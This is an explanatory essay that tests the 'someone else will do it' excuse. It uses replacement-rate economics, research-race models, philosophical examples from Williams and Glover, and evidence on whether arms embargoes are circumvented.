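# Does "someone else will do it" hold up? The evidence on replacement when a worker, firm or country withdraws

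## What does "someone else will do it" claim, and how can it be tested?

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is a common defence of taking part in an activity that people consider harmful. Arms exporters use it, as do people who take jobs in contested industries or build risky technology. The defence combines a moral claim, that a person who changes nothing is not to blame, with an empirical claim, that refusing would change nothing. The empirical claim predicts that when one party withdraws, others will make up for what it stops doing. Testing this prediction requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the person, firm or country had not acted as it did.

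The Trump administration relied on this prediction in 2019. On 24 May it announced more than $8 billion in potential arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. As Kessler (2019) reports in *Trump Vetoes Challenge to Arab Arms Sales*, it used a rarely invoked emergency provision to avoid review by Congress. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee objected to the way Saudi Arabia was using American weapons in Yemen, where coalition air strikes had hit hospitals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House committee challenges weapon sales to Saudi Arabia* (2019). Trump answered such objections in an interview that Euronews (2019) published. If the Saudis could not do business with the United States, he said, "They'll do business with the Russians or with the Chinese." His officials put it more formally. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2019)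 warned that blocking the sales could create an opening for competitors, and noted that Russia and China were looking for new arms markets, especially in countries with lower budgets or with old Soviet equipment. (Saudi Arabia, a rich country with an American-equipped military, fits neither description well.)

A job-seeker can reason in the same way. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a person considering a job that some people think is harmful, such as one in parts of finance, in order to donate money or build skills. The person decides that the direct harm does not matter because somebody else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours had used this idea as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, but it withdrew the simple version in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* and apologised for not correcting it sooner.

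Philosophers gave the argument its standard examples in the 1970s. In *Against Utilitarianism*, part of a 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the post will go to a contemporary without his scruples who would probably pursue the research more zealously. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, George should accept. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), from Pomona College, explains that Williams objected to the utilitarian reasoning because it misses why George finds the decision hard, though he did not claim that its answer must be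 wrong.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses British arms supplies to South Africa and a scientist in nearly the same position as George. Glover was willing to judge such cases by their consequences, but he denied that "someone else will do it" settles what the consequences are. A scientist who declines the post might find more useful research to do, might influence colleagues by refusing on principle, and could campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Williams thought such effects negligible for George, who is not a public figure and whose colleagues have probably made up their minds already. Glover granted that an obscure scientist may have little influence where someone like Bertrand Russell would have had a great deal. How much a refusal influences others is a factual question that thought experiments cannot settle.

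### Quantity, quality, timing and terms

"Someone else will do it" combines four predictions: others will do the same amount of the thing, do it equally well, do it equally soon, and do it on the same terms (price, conditions and safeguards). A replacement can match the quantity without matching the quality, timing or terms.

In defending the 2019 sales, the administration conceded that the alternatives differed in quality and terms. Trump told his interviewer that America made the best equipment in the world, though he called the Russian and Chinese alternatives great as well. The administration conceded much more about terms. R. Clarke Cooper, the assistant secretary of state, told the House committee in *Testimony of R. Clarke Cooper* (2019) that Russia and China wanted to replace the United States as the "supplier of choice". He said they put less weight, if any, on the risk that a buyer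 will use weapons to abuse human rights or break humanitarian law. The White House also argued that American precision-guided munitions would help the Saudis reduce civilian casualties.

If Cooper was right, replacing American weapons with the same quantity from other suppliers would have left Yemeni civilians worse off than continued American sales. A critic could agree that the replacements would differ but conclude the opposite, because an air force with worse equipment may do less damage. Both have given up the claim that nothing would change, and they disagree about whether the change would be for better or worse. Settling that requires evidence about what the weapons do and who controls their use, as well as who sells them.

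Timing looks like the hardest part of changing arms suppliers. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth*, an article from a team at the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out that long-standing customers of the United States have built their maintenance, logistics and training around American equipment. Russian or Chinese equipment is unlikely to fit into those systems, and a buyer that builds parallel ones spends money and time and may be less ready to fight in the meantime. Economists call these burdens switching costs. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* treats the choice as a weighing of costs and benefits, and a buyer with enough money and a strong enough grievance may still decide to switch.

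In the labour market, the same four predictions can fail in either direction. 80,000 Hours observes that an employer who loses its preferred candidate may find nobody else at the same salary, and that the next candidate may be much worse at the job. George's rival, by contrast, would do more of the harmful work than George would. Glover considers a scientist who accepts the weapons post planning to work as slowly as he can without losing it. The scientist takes the job because he expects his replacement would behave differently, so he does not believe he is fully replaceable.

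### One worker, one organisation, a whole group

How much replacement to expect depends on who withdraws. When one worker refuses a job, the replacement comes from the other applicants. When an organisation stops an activity, the replacement comes from competitors with spare capacity or from new entrants. When a whole group withdraws together, such as every qualified chemist or every country that makes a certain missile, only outsiders can replace them, and there may be none.

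The answers at these levels can differ for the same product. A manufacturer may be able to replace any of its welders within weeks and still be the only company in the world that makes a particular aircraft, while a firm with five close rivals may depend on one engineer it cannot replace. Defense One mentions that some advanced systems have a single producer and that exporters sometimes collectively restrict sales to a country. In either situation, a buyer may not find another seller. Unilateral withdrawal, where one party stops alone, therefore has to be kept separate from coordinated withdrawal, where several stop together, because a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

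People often answer the excuse by asking what would happen if everyone used it. Glover doubted that this helps. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a complete description of the scientist's act must include the fact that an equally qualified person is ready to take the post. Asking what would happen if everybody *in that situation* accepted then tends to give the same answer as asking about one person. We can still reasonably ask what would happen if all the chemists refused, but that question concerns a different act, which no single chemist can perform.

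Glover also distinguished being replaceable from making only a small difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 villagers each have a plate of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all of them lose their lunch. If one bandit stayed at home, nobody would replace him and 100 more beans would be left on the plates, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Likewise, a worker who is one of ten thousand on a project may contribute very little and still be irreplaceable, in the sense that nobody would make up her share if she left.

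### The replacement rate

The replacement rate is the share of a withdrawn activity that others make up within a stated time. Suppose that a supplier withdraws 100 units and that other suppliers add 60 units which they would not otherwise have supplied. The replacement rate is then 60%, and the total falls by 40 units. The literature on climate policy calls the same thing leakage. For a withdrawal of 100 units the possible outcomes look like this:

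| Outcome | Change in what others supply | Change in the total | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | +100 | 0 | 100% |
| Partial substitution | +60 | −40 | 60% |
| Absent substitution | 0 | −100 | 0% |
| Negative replacement | −20 | −120 | −20% |

The excuse holds only if the replacement rate is close to 100%. If the rate is much lower, withdrawing still has a real effect. 80,000 Hours points out that even at a rate of 50%, half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. The rate could also exceed 100% if George's rival is as zealous as the older chemist expects.

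Negative replacement means that others cut back too, so the total falls by more than the withdrawing party's own share. Glover described one way this could happen, which he called a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it drops, and more people stop buying. Similarly, if a refusal makes a line of work less respectable, colleagues could start refusing too. He added that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will run, so the possibility of one is a poor basis for a forecast.

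A replacement rate means little unless its period is stated. If a post stays vacant for six months and then goes to an equally productive person, the rate is 0% over the first six months, 50% over the first year and 95% over ten years, so people who disagree about whether the first worker was replaceable can both be right if they have different periods in mind. The rate also depends on the unit. Substitution can be complete when measured in aircraft delivered but very small when measured in working aircraft with trained crews, and neither measure includes the terms of the sale. Economists try to predict the rate from elasticities, which measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price, but these predictions still need to be checked against real withdrawals.

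### What the successor would have done anyway

The 2019 dispute did not provide such a check, because nobody could observe what Saudi Arabia would have bought if the United States had refused to sell. Trump vetoed the resolutions against the sales, and on 29 July the Senate failed to override him, with at most 46 of 87 votes in favour, according to Kessler.

Even if the sales had stopped, a Chinese delivery in the following months would have proved little. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House committee, said in the *McCaul Opening Statement at Hearing on U.S. Arms Sales in the Gulf* that Saudi Arabia had reportedly been buying ballistic missiles from China. The United States was still selling to Saudi Arabia at the time. Buyers may also turn to other suppliers because American industry can't deliver. Thaler and Cormarie (2026), in *Understanding Partner Preferences in the Selection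 of Defense Capabilities*, warn that it might be unable to meet sudden spikes in demand. Purchases like these would have happened without a withdrawal, so counting them as replacement makes the withdrawing party look more replaceable than it is.

A hypothetical market shows how large the error can be. One seller supplies 100 units a year and its rivals supply 300. The seller leaves, and a year later the rivals supply 360. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a replacement rate of 60%, but the true rate depends on how much the rivals would have supplied if the seller had stayed. If the market was growing and they would have reached 340 anyway, the departure caused only 20 of the extra units, and the true rate is 20%. If a recession would have reduced their supply to 280, the departure caused 80 extra units, and the true rate is 80%.

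Researchers deal with this by adding a comparison group, a similar market that no seller left, and measuring how its suppliers changed over the same year. If comparable suppliers there went from 300 to 340, they subtract that rise of 40 from the rise of 60 and attribute the remaining 20 to the departure. This method, known as difference in differences, assumes that the two markets would have moved in parallel without the departure. Evidence that they moved in parallel in earlier years makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

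The method also goes wrong when the withdrawal affects the comparison group. Rivals may serve the abandoned customers by diverting goods from the comparison market. That market then grows more slowly than it would have without the withdrawal, so the estimate of replacement is too high. 80,000 Hours describes a similar problem in the labour market, where whoever fills the vacant post is no longer free to work somewhere else. A full estimate would also have to account for the job they would otherwise have done.

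Even a good comparison group does not explain why one seller left and the other stayed. The best evidence therefore comes from natural experiments, which are events that remove some workers or suppliers but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a fire might destroy one of several similar factories. The timing of the fire has nothing to do with demand for the product, so later differences between that factory's customers and the other factories' customers are probably due to its loss.

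Voluntary withdrawals, which are the ones the excuse is about, rarely have this property. Companies often leave activities that are already in decline. If a firm sold 100 units last year but would have sold only 50 this year, and its rivals add 30 units because it left, the replacement rate looks like 30% against last year's sales but is actually 60%. The rate can also look too high, since a firm may leave because stronger rivals were already taking its customers, and their continued growth is then mistaken for replacement. Similarly, workers who resign in protest may have had another job lined up, and a government may find it easiest to suspend exports to a customer that was buying little.

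A single job offer usually has no comparison group. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. The answer is only a forecast, and it comes from someone who may want the applicant to accept, but the employer knows how many other people applied and how good they were.

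## How much replacement does economic theory predict?

Two simple economic models can predict a replacement rate. The supply and demand model applies to goods and workers that have substitutes, and predicts how much of a withdrawn quantity is replaced. Models of research races, in which several teams pursue the same result and the first to reach it gets most of the reward, predict how much one team's withdrawal delays the result.

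### One supplier leaves a market

In a hypothetical market, many firms sell the same product and buyers purchase 10,000 units a year. A supplier that sold 100 of those units stops. At the old price, buyers still want 10,000 units but only 9,900 are available, so the price rises. The higher price leads the remaining suppliers to produce more and some buyers to buy less. The price stops rising when the extra production and the reduction in purchases add up to 100 units.

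Elasticities determine how the gap divides. Let e_s be the elasticity of the other suppliers' supply and e_d the elasticity of demand. Demand falls when the price rises, so e_d is negative, and |e_d| is its size without the minus sign. If the price rises by p per cent, the other suppliers produce about e_s × p per cent more and buyers take about |e_d| × p per cent less. The departing supplier had 1% of the market, so the price rises until

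e_s × p + |e_d| × p = 1

which means that p = 1 / (e_s + |e_d|). The other suppliers' part of the adjustment is e_s × p, and therefore

replacement rate = e_s / (e_s + |e_d|)

A supplier with 0.1% of the market would get the same answer as one with 1%.

With an e_s of 1.5 and an |e_d| of 0.5, the price rises by 0.5%. The others add 75 units, buyers take 25 fewer, and the replacement rate is 75%. If the two elasticities are swapped, the price still rises by 0.5%, but the others add only 25 units and the rate is 25%, so the replacement rate can't be inferred from the price rise alone.

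Full replacement requires either that the other suppliers will produce any amount at the old price or that buyers will want the same quantity at any price. Even 95% replacement requires supply from the others to be 19 times as responsive to price as demand is. None of the lost output is replaced if the other suppliers cannot expand or if buyers will not pay more than the old price.

The formula holds for small withdrawals. When a large supplier leaves, fewer rivals remain to respond, so in the first example the departure of a firm with 20% of the market would lower the replacement rate from 75% to a little over 70%. The formula also assumes that all units are identical and that sellers respond only to price. Under those assumptions the rate cannot fall below zero or exceed 100%, so the formula does not cover Glover's spiral of refusals or George's zealous rival.

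### One worker leaves an occupation

The same formula applies to labour if workers are the suppliers, employers are the buyers and the wage is the price. When a worker leaves an occupation, the wage rises very slightly, which draws in some other workers and leads employers to hire fewer people. The replacement rate is higher when outsiders move in readily and lower when employers readily cut posts.

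In 2014 Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan approached the question from the other side, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*. The article asks how many more jobs of a given type exist, on average, because one more person joins the pool of workers. In a competitive market the answer lies between zero and one. It equals |e_d| / (e_s + |e_d|), which is one minus the replacement rate. For small changes leaving mirrors joining, so the estimates convert directly:

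| Type of job | Extra jobs per entrant | Implied replacement rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed professions with a fixed number of places | about 0 | about 100% | Qualified applicants are waiting for each place |
| Banking and consultancy | under 0.5 | over 50% | Workers move easily between industries |
| Charities | perhaps 0.5 to 1 | perhaps 0 to 50% | Workers want this work in particular and stay when pay falls |
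| Very specialised posts | close to 1 | close to 0 | The employer cannot find enough suitable people |

The example of a very specialised employer was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had said publicly it struggled to find people who met its criteria.

In a licensed profession, the replacement rate can change a lot over one career. Britain had a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors, so when an applicant turned one down, somebody else took it. There is no similar queue of people waiting to replace a qualified doctor who quits. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan guessed that the supply of qualified doctors and the demand for them were about equally unresponsive to pay, which gives a replacement rate of 50%. He also considered reasonable another writer's estimate of 0.6 extra jobs per doctor, which gives a rate of 40%. A minimum wage can have the same effect as a fixed number of places. If it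 holds pay above the market level, as the article suggests for garment factories in Asia, more people want the work than employers will hire, so a worker who leaves doesn't change how many are employed.

All these figures are reasoned guesses. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan acknowledged that research had revealed little about the elasticities of individual industries, because measuring them requires rare natural experiments and excellent data. Estimates for nurses vary widely. One study estimated the elasticity of their supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one estimated it at 0.1. If the hospital's demand had an elasticity of 0.5, the first study's estimates would imply that between 72% and 88% of a departing nurse's work is replaced, and the later estimate would imply 17%.

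The calculation also counts jobs, whereas the excuse is about what those jobs produce. An employer that cannot fill a job may ask the remaining staff to work longer hours. Output then recovers more than employment does, so counting jobs understates how replaceable the departing worker was.

### Firms that hire everyone good enough

Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, describes firms that hire every good enough applicant they can find, a practice he calls threshold hiring. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he does not consider unethical. If someone declines a job at such a firm, nobody takes her place and the firm has one employee fewer. In the formula, the firm's demand for talent is infinitely elastic and the replacement rate is zero.

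Paul, a commenter on the essay, doubted that the rate would stay at zero, because something must determine where a firm sets its threshold. A trading firm wants anyone who will earn more than they cost, and how much a new trader can earn depends on how many others are already in the business. As people leave finance, the work becomes more profitable for those who remain, so firms can lower the threshold and still profit from slightly weaker candidates. People whom no firm would have hired before then make up part of the loss. A single firm's recruiters would not notice this, since they apply the same rule to each applicant. If Paul is right, Kuhn's zero looks like a short-run answer for one firm, with partial replacement across the industry over a longer period.

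Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours also commented that in ordinary job markets, one more worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, which corresponds to a replacement rate between 20% and 80%. He did not think this justified treating a person's direct contribution as negligible, and he said that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that someone in a harmful career had no net effect. But in his 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, he conceded that the organisation had sometimes suggested in its early days that a person's direct impact is typically near zero.

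That article also describes readers who misused the argument in the opposite direction, concluding that there was little point in working for a very effective charity because another applicant would do the job. Todd worried that the argument had put people off valuable work, including at 80,000 Hours itself. Anyone who uses replaceability to dismiss the harm of a banking job while taking full credit for a charity job therefore needs a reason to think that the two replacement rates differ. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's guesses provide one, but they only justify counting part of the harm of the banking job and part of the good of the charity job.

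### Is one person too small to matter?

A fraction of a job can seem like an artefact of the algebra, because no employer creates 0.4 of a post and employers in a large industry will hardly notice that one person has left. This objection reasonably describes what usually happens, since employers don't revise their plans over tiny changes in the labour market.

If many people leaving has an effect, then one person leaving must have an effect on average. Suppose an employer closes 40 posts each time its pool of applicants shrinks by 100, and otherwise doesn't change its plans. Ninety-nine of every hundred departures have no effect on the number of posts, and the hundredth causes the employer to close 40. Someone who doesn't know how many others have left has a 1% chance of being the hundredth, so their leaving removes 0.4 posts in expectation, and the expected replacement rate is 60%. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan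 makes the more general point that if 1,000 extra workers move a market, each has a thousandth of the group's effect in expectation, even if one extra worker appears to have none.

This answer depends on not knowing where the threshold lies. If an applicant knows that 300 equally good people applied for a single post and that the employer is determined to fill it, she can reasonably assume that her decision has almost no chance of crossing the threshold. If she knows instead that the employer will cancel the project unless she accepts, her effect is far larger than the average.

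### One team leaves a research race

A research race needs a different calculation because a discovery has to happen only once, so a withdrawal can mainly change when it happens. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms pursuing one innovation, with the reward going only to the first to finish. Each firm has a constant success rate, h, until one of them finishes. A firm working alone with a yearly rate of 0.1 would take ten years on average and have about a 9.5% chance of finishing within any given year.

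If the teams' chances are independent, their rates add up to nh. A process that produces nh successes a year takes 1/(nh) years, on average, to produce the first one:

expected wait = 1 / (nh)

Suppose five teams are pursuing the same discovery, each with a rate of 0.1 per year. Their total rate is 0.5, so the expected wait is 2 years. If one team leaves, the total falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 2.5 years. The replacement rate for research effort is zero, because the other four teams have not changed what they do. One of them will still make the discovery, so "someone else will do it" is true in that sense, but the discovery is expected half a year later.

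The half-year is an average over two cases. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains that in models of this kind, a team's chance of winning is its share of the total rate. The departing team therefore had a 20% chance of finishing first. In that case, the world must wait another 2.5 years, on average, for one of the other four, and 20% of 2.5 years is half a year. In the other 80% of cases, another team would have won anyway and the departure causes no delay. So a team's decision to quit can have a small expected effect, even though the absence of the actual winner would have meant a long delay.

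Teams are rarely equal. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical paper on contests, gives the expected wait for two teams with rates x and y as 1/(x + y). If the total rate is again 0.5 but the departing team accounted for half of it, the expected wait doubles from 2 years to 4. The delay also depends on the number of teams. When one of 20 teams with rates of 0.1 each leaves, the expected delay is about ten days, compared with five years when one of two such teams leaves.

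The answer again depends on the period. With five equal teams, the chance of a discovery within two years is 63%, and with four it is 55%. Within ten years it is over 98% in both cases. A person who cares only whether the discovery eventually happens can call the fifth team replaceable, but its withdrawal matters to someone who needs two years to prepare for the discovery.

The constant success rate is a strong assumption because, as Doraszelski (2003) notes, it makes a firm's past research irrelevant to its present chances. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of work on competition and innovation, describes races in which knowledge accumulates instead. If a firm is sure to succeed once it has done enough research, a rival that falls far behind may give up because it can no longer win. That rival's exit doesn't change when the innovation arrives, but the leader's exit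 could delay it by years. When success is uncertain, the lead may shrink even if no firm exits. In Doraszelski's simulations, firms with a large stock of knowledge sometimes ease off while those behind them work harder to catch up.

### Teams that learn from each other, and rivals that react

The basic formula assumes that no team's work affects another's. Suppose the departing team had published its results, and reading them had raised each of the other four teams' rates from 0.09 to 0.1. Without new results from that team, the four fall back to 0.09 each, so their total rate is 0.36 and the expected wait is 2.8 years. The total rate has fallen by 0.14, more than the departing team's own rate of 0.1, so the replacement rate is minus 40%.

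Learning can also make a late withdrawal less effective. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a two-stage race, modelled by the economist Choi, in which nobody knows at first how hard the task is. One firm's early success then helps its opponent, because it shows that the task is easier than they might have feared. If a team demonstrates a partial success and then quits, its rivals still have that information.

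Shared methods also weaken independence. If all five teams rely on the same untested idea and it is wrong, they will all fail, so losing one team would not change the outcome. A team that pursues a different idea may be much harder to replace than you would expect from its share of the budget.

Rivals may also change how hard they work after an exit, and two classic models disagree about how. In Loury's model, each firm pays for its research at the start. With more competitors, each firm is less likely to win the prize and so invests less, although together they still reach the discovery sooner. After an exit, the remaining firms therefore each invest more, but not enough to prevent a delay.

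Lee and Wilde (1980), in an article also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the assumption about costs. In their model, each firm pays a fixed amount at the start and then a running cost until one firm wins. Each firm now spends more when it has more rivals, because it gains less from taking its time when another firm may soon win. After a firm exits, the remaining firms therefore spend less, and the discovery comes even later than the simple formula predicts.

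The following figures are invented to show what these reactions would mean when one of five equal teams leaves:

| Reaction of the other four | Rate of each | Expected wait | Replacement rate for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make up the whole loss | 0.125 | 2.0 years | 100% |
| They speed up, as in Loury | 0.11 | 2.3 years | 40% |
| They do not react | 0.10 | 2.5 years | 0% |
| They relax, as in Lee and Wilde | 0.09 | 2.8 years | −40% |

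Full replacement of effort is possible in theory. In *Market Structure and Schumpeterian Growth*, the industry's total demand for research inputs does not depend on the number of firms if firms that succeed at the same time then compete on price. Demand is higher if they collude instead. Delbono and Lambertini found in simulations of a single race model that total effort could rise with market concentration, fall with it, or rise and then fall. Predicting even whether rivals would increase or reduce their effort therefore requires details of the particular race, such as when firms pay their costs and what the winner gains.

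*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, with AI companies as the motivating example, whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, each firm continues even if the other stops. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. If both firms are rational, know this about each other and can see immediately when the other stops, one firm's withdrawal leads the other to stop too, so the replacement rate is negative. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, both may continue until the disaster happens. They may also do so if each doubts that the other would ever stop, and they always do if that doubt is strong enough.

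### Six conditions to look for

The models leave the replacement rate open, but they identify facts about a real withdrawal that should move it up or down.

1. Spare capacity makes supply elastic. Rivals with idle production lines, or employers with a list of qualified applicants, can replace a loss at little extra cost. Where everyone already works at full stretch, replacement has to wait for new factories or newly trained people.

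2. Switching costs push replacement below what the market model predicts, since the model lets buyers change supplier for nothing. Replacement should be slowest among the customers most closely tied to the supplier that left.

3. The number of willing and independent substitutes matters more than the number of firms that could do the work in principle. Some of those firms may refuse it for the same reason as the first. Others may depend on a part, a licence or a body of research that only the departing firm provided.

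4. A withdrawn asset may pass to another owner. A mining company that wants to leave coal can close its mine or sell it. If it sells and the buyer digs at the same pace, output does not fall at all, even though no competitor has expanded. A researcher who resigns and joins a rival likewise takes her skills with her, and the race loses much less than her old team does.

5. Coordination reduces the number of outsiders who can respond. In the race with five equal teams, one departure costs half a year, so three departures, each judged alone, seem to cost a year and a half. If the three leave together, the expected wait rises from 2 years to 5.

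6. The time allowed affects both sides of a market. If e_s is 0.2 in the first year and 2 after ten years, while |e_d| stays at 0.5, the replacement rate climbs from 29% to 80%. Buyers adapt as well, however. If |e_d| also reaches 2, because they have found other ways to meet their needs, the rate after ten years is only 50%.

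## When one country stops selling arms, do others fill the order?

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons to a particular country or armed group. When the United Nations or the European Union imposes one, many sellers withdraw together, which leaves the buyer with fewer alternative suppliers than if a single exporter had refused. The claim that "someone else will do it" should therefore be weakest for embargoes. There are also enough embargoes to study statistically, which is not true of single refusals. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) counts 34 multilateral embargoes in force in 2019, of which the UN had imposed 12, the EU 19 and other organisations three.

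### Small arms in the customs records

In *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2021) measured how embargoes affected the trade in these weapons between 1990 and 2017. Small arms are weapons for one person, such as pistols and rifles, while light weapons, such as mortars and heavy machine guns, need a small crew. The data consist of 79,245 observations on 9,275 pairs of countries, each giving the value of one country's sales to the other in one year.

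The study used a gravity model, the standard tool for studying trade between pairs of countries. The model predicts more trade between large economies and less between countries separated by obstacles such as distance, and an embargo can be included as another obstacle. The study compared each pair of countries with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the pair. It also removed changes common to all pairs in a given year, and adjusted for changes in the buyer's income, military spending, political system and involvement in civil war. Adjusting for war is important because countries at war often face embargoes and also want more weapons. In this study, civil war was associated with a rise of about 20% in a country's small-arms imports.

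After these adjustments, exports to a country under embargo were 33% lower than the model would otherwise predict. This is the drop after any replacement by other sellers, because the model covers both exporters bound by the embargo and exporters that were not.

To turn the 33% figure into a replacement rate, we need to know how much the embargoing countries used to sell. Suppose a country imported 100 units before the embargo and its total imports fell by 33. If the embargoing countries had supplied 60 of the 100 and stopped completely, others replaced 27 of those 60, or 45%. If they had supplied 40, others replaced only 7, or about 18%. These rates are only illustrations, because the 33% is an average over pairs of countries that counts a small trading relationship as much as a large one, and because some countries that join an embargo break it.

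The estimate may also miss part of the effect because the data include only the years in which a pair recorded a sale. A seller that stops completely is therefore left out instead of being counted as a 100% fall in sales.

EU embargoes reduced exports by 37%. The estimated fall under UN embargoes was about 21%, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Baronchelli and colleagues had expected EU embargoes to reduce exports more, since a small group of similar countries can agree on a policy and enforce it more easily than the whole UN can, and the EU already runs a common trade policy. But their evidence for a difference is thin. Based on the published margins of error, the EU effect could plausibly be a fall of 19% to 51%, and the UN effect could be anything from a 44% fall to a 10% rise. Most of the observations under a UN embargo were also under an EU one, so the two estimates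 don't describe separate sets of countries.

The size of the fall also depends on which records go into the calculation:

| Records used | All embargoes | EU embargoes | UN embargoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small arms | −33% | −37% | −21% |
| Military weapons only | −33% | −35% | −27% |
| All small arms, with the comparison group reweighted | −29% | −34% | +8% |
| Without shipments that may have included other equipment | −23% | −29% | −12% |
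| Without the largest and smallest trades | −29% | −35% | −16% |

None of the UN figures differs from zero at the usual 5% level, though the one for military weapons comes close. Governments may mostly ban sales to countries that already buy little, so the reweighting gives more weight to the buyers without an embargo that most resemble those with one. The largest change is in the fourth row, which leaves out the records that may have included equipment other than small arms. These were about a quarter of the original records, and the estimated effect drops by ten percentage points without them.

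All these figures come from customs records, which omit smuggled weapons, so smuggling could have made up for the whole fall in legal trade without appearing in them. Baronchelli and colleagues looked for two indirect signs of evasion. The first was the relabelling of military weapons as sporting arms. Some embargoes exempt hunting and sporting guns, and others are vague about them. For example, Austria, Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain kept exporting sporting arms to China under an EU embargo that referred only to "arms". If sellers were relabelling weapons, sales of sporting arms to embargoed countries should have risen, but they did not. The researchers did not consider this conclusive, because a civil war raised a country's imports of sporting arms by about 35%, which hints that some of these guns are used in the fighting.

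The second sign was a rise in imports by neighbouring countries, from which weapons could cross the border. Baronchelli and colleagues found no such rise.

### Weapons delivered next door

Bove and Böhmelt found that when a country at war came under a mandatory UN or EU arms embargo, arms imports into neighbouring countries rose by more than 70% relative to imports into countries whose neighbour was at war but not under such an embargo. They made this comparison because a country that borders a war may buy more weapons simply because it is afraid. Their study covered major conventional weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery, missiles and warships, from 1960 to 2018.

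Bove and Böhmelt also followed individual exporters and found that, under an embargo, an exporter tended to sell less to the country at war and more to its neighbours. They consider this consistent with diversion, in which a seller delivers weapons legally to a neighbour and somebody then moves them across the border. In 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely breaking an embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo during the region's long-running war. Both countries denied it. Syrian rebels, who were under an EU embargo until mid-2013, relied on weapons smuggled from Iraq, Lebanon and Turkey, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade* (2014).

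The statistics do not show any weapons crossing a border, and the neighbours may have kept what they bought. Bove and Böhmelt found that countries next to an embargoed state were no more likely to end up in a war with another country. This is only weak evidence against fear as the reason for buying, since governments also arm against threats that never materialise. Exporters might also have offered their unsold stock to the nearest customers.

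Imports rose only where the neighbour and the embargoed state were not hostile to each other. This also suggests diversion, since a government arming out of fear would presumably arm most against a hostile neighbour. The increase was smaller for neighbours with a high international standing, which have more to lose from being caught. But the study doesn't establish what share of the extra weapons reached the embargoed country. If a neighbour's imports rise from 50 units to 85, the extra 35 could replace anywhere from none to 35 of the units the embargoed country lost.

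Bove and Böhmelt report a similar pattern for the number of small-arms deals, so the type of weapon does not explain why the two studies disagree. Their comparison was narrower, since it included only countries with a neighbour at war, and their main data did not depend on customs declarations. Both teams found that embargoes cut direct sales, but it is still unclear how much of the lost supply arrives through neighbouring countries instead.

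*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) uses share prices to look for illegal sales. If a company is secretly supplying a country under embargo, its shares should rise when the war there suddenly intensifies, because investors may know about sales that customs officers miss. Share prices showed this pattern among arms makers based in countries with high corruption and little transparency about arms sales, and the result held in 13 of 18 events. Legal sellers may therefore comply with an embargo while others secretly take some of their business.

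### Why some embargoes leak more than others

*Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* (Klomp, 2025) pooled more than 150 published estimates and found an average effect that was weak, though statistically distinguishable from zero. But embargoes that were comprehensive, legally binding and imposed by several parties substantially reduced deliveries of major weapons, especially in the first year. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska, 2008) examined 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005 and found a notable effect on arms imports in about 30% of them.

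Both results fit the expectation that replacement depends on how many willing sellers are left. The stronger effect in the first year could mean that buyers need time to find new sellers and pay for the change, but it could also mean that sellers become less careful about complying as the years pass.

Some arms reach countries under embargo legally. *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath 2024), published by the German research institute SWP, explains that recent Security Council decisions have mostly created or extended exemptions for the security forces of the country concerned. The paper concentrates on Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. In such places there is a high risk that weapons delivered legally to government forces will be diverted to other fighters. Other problems are smuggling and the spread of drones and improvised explosive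 devices, whose parts are harder to control than finished weapons.

Governments also break embargoes openly. Bove and Böhmelt cite earlier research showing that Russia and the United Kingdom supplied missiles and combat aircraft engines to embargoed forces during the UN embargo on Yugoslavia. *Business as Usual*, a report on the eleven largest exporters between 1990 and 2018, found very little evidence that war made them hold back, whatever their stated policies. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT, 2024) quotes this finding to criticise the exporters. The finding also supports the exporters' premise that others would sell if they didn't, since a country at war can apparently count on finding willing sellers.

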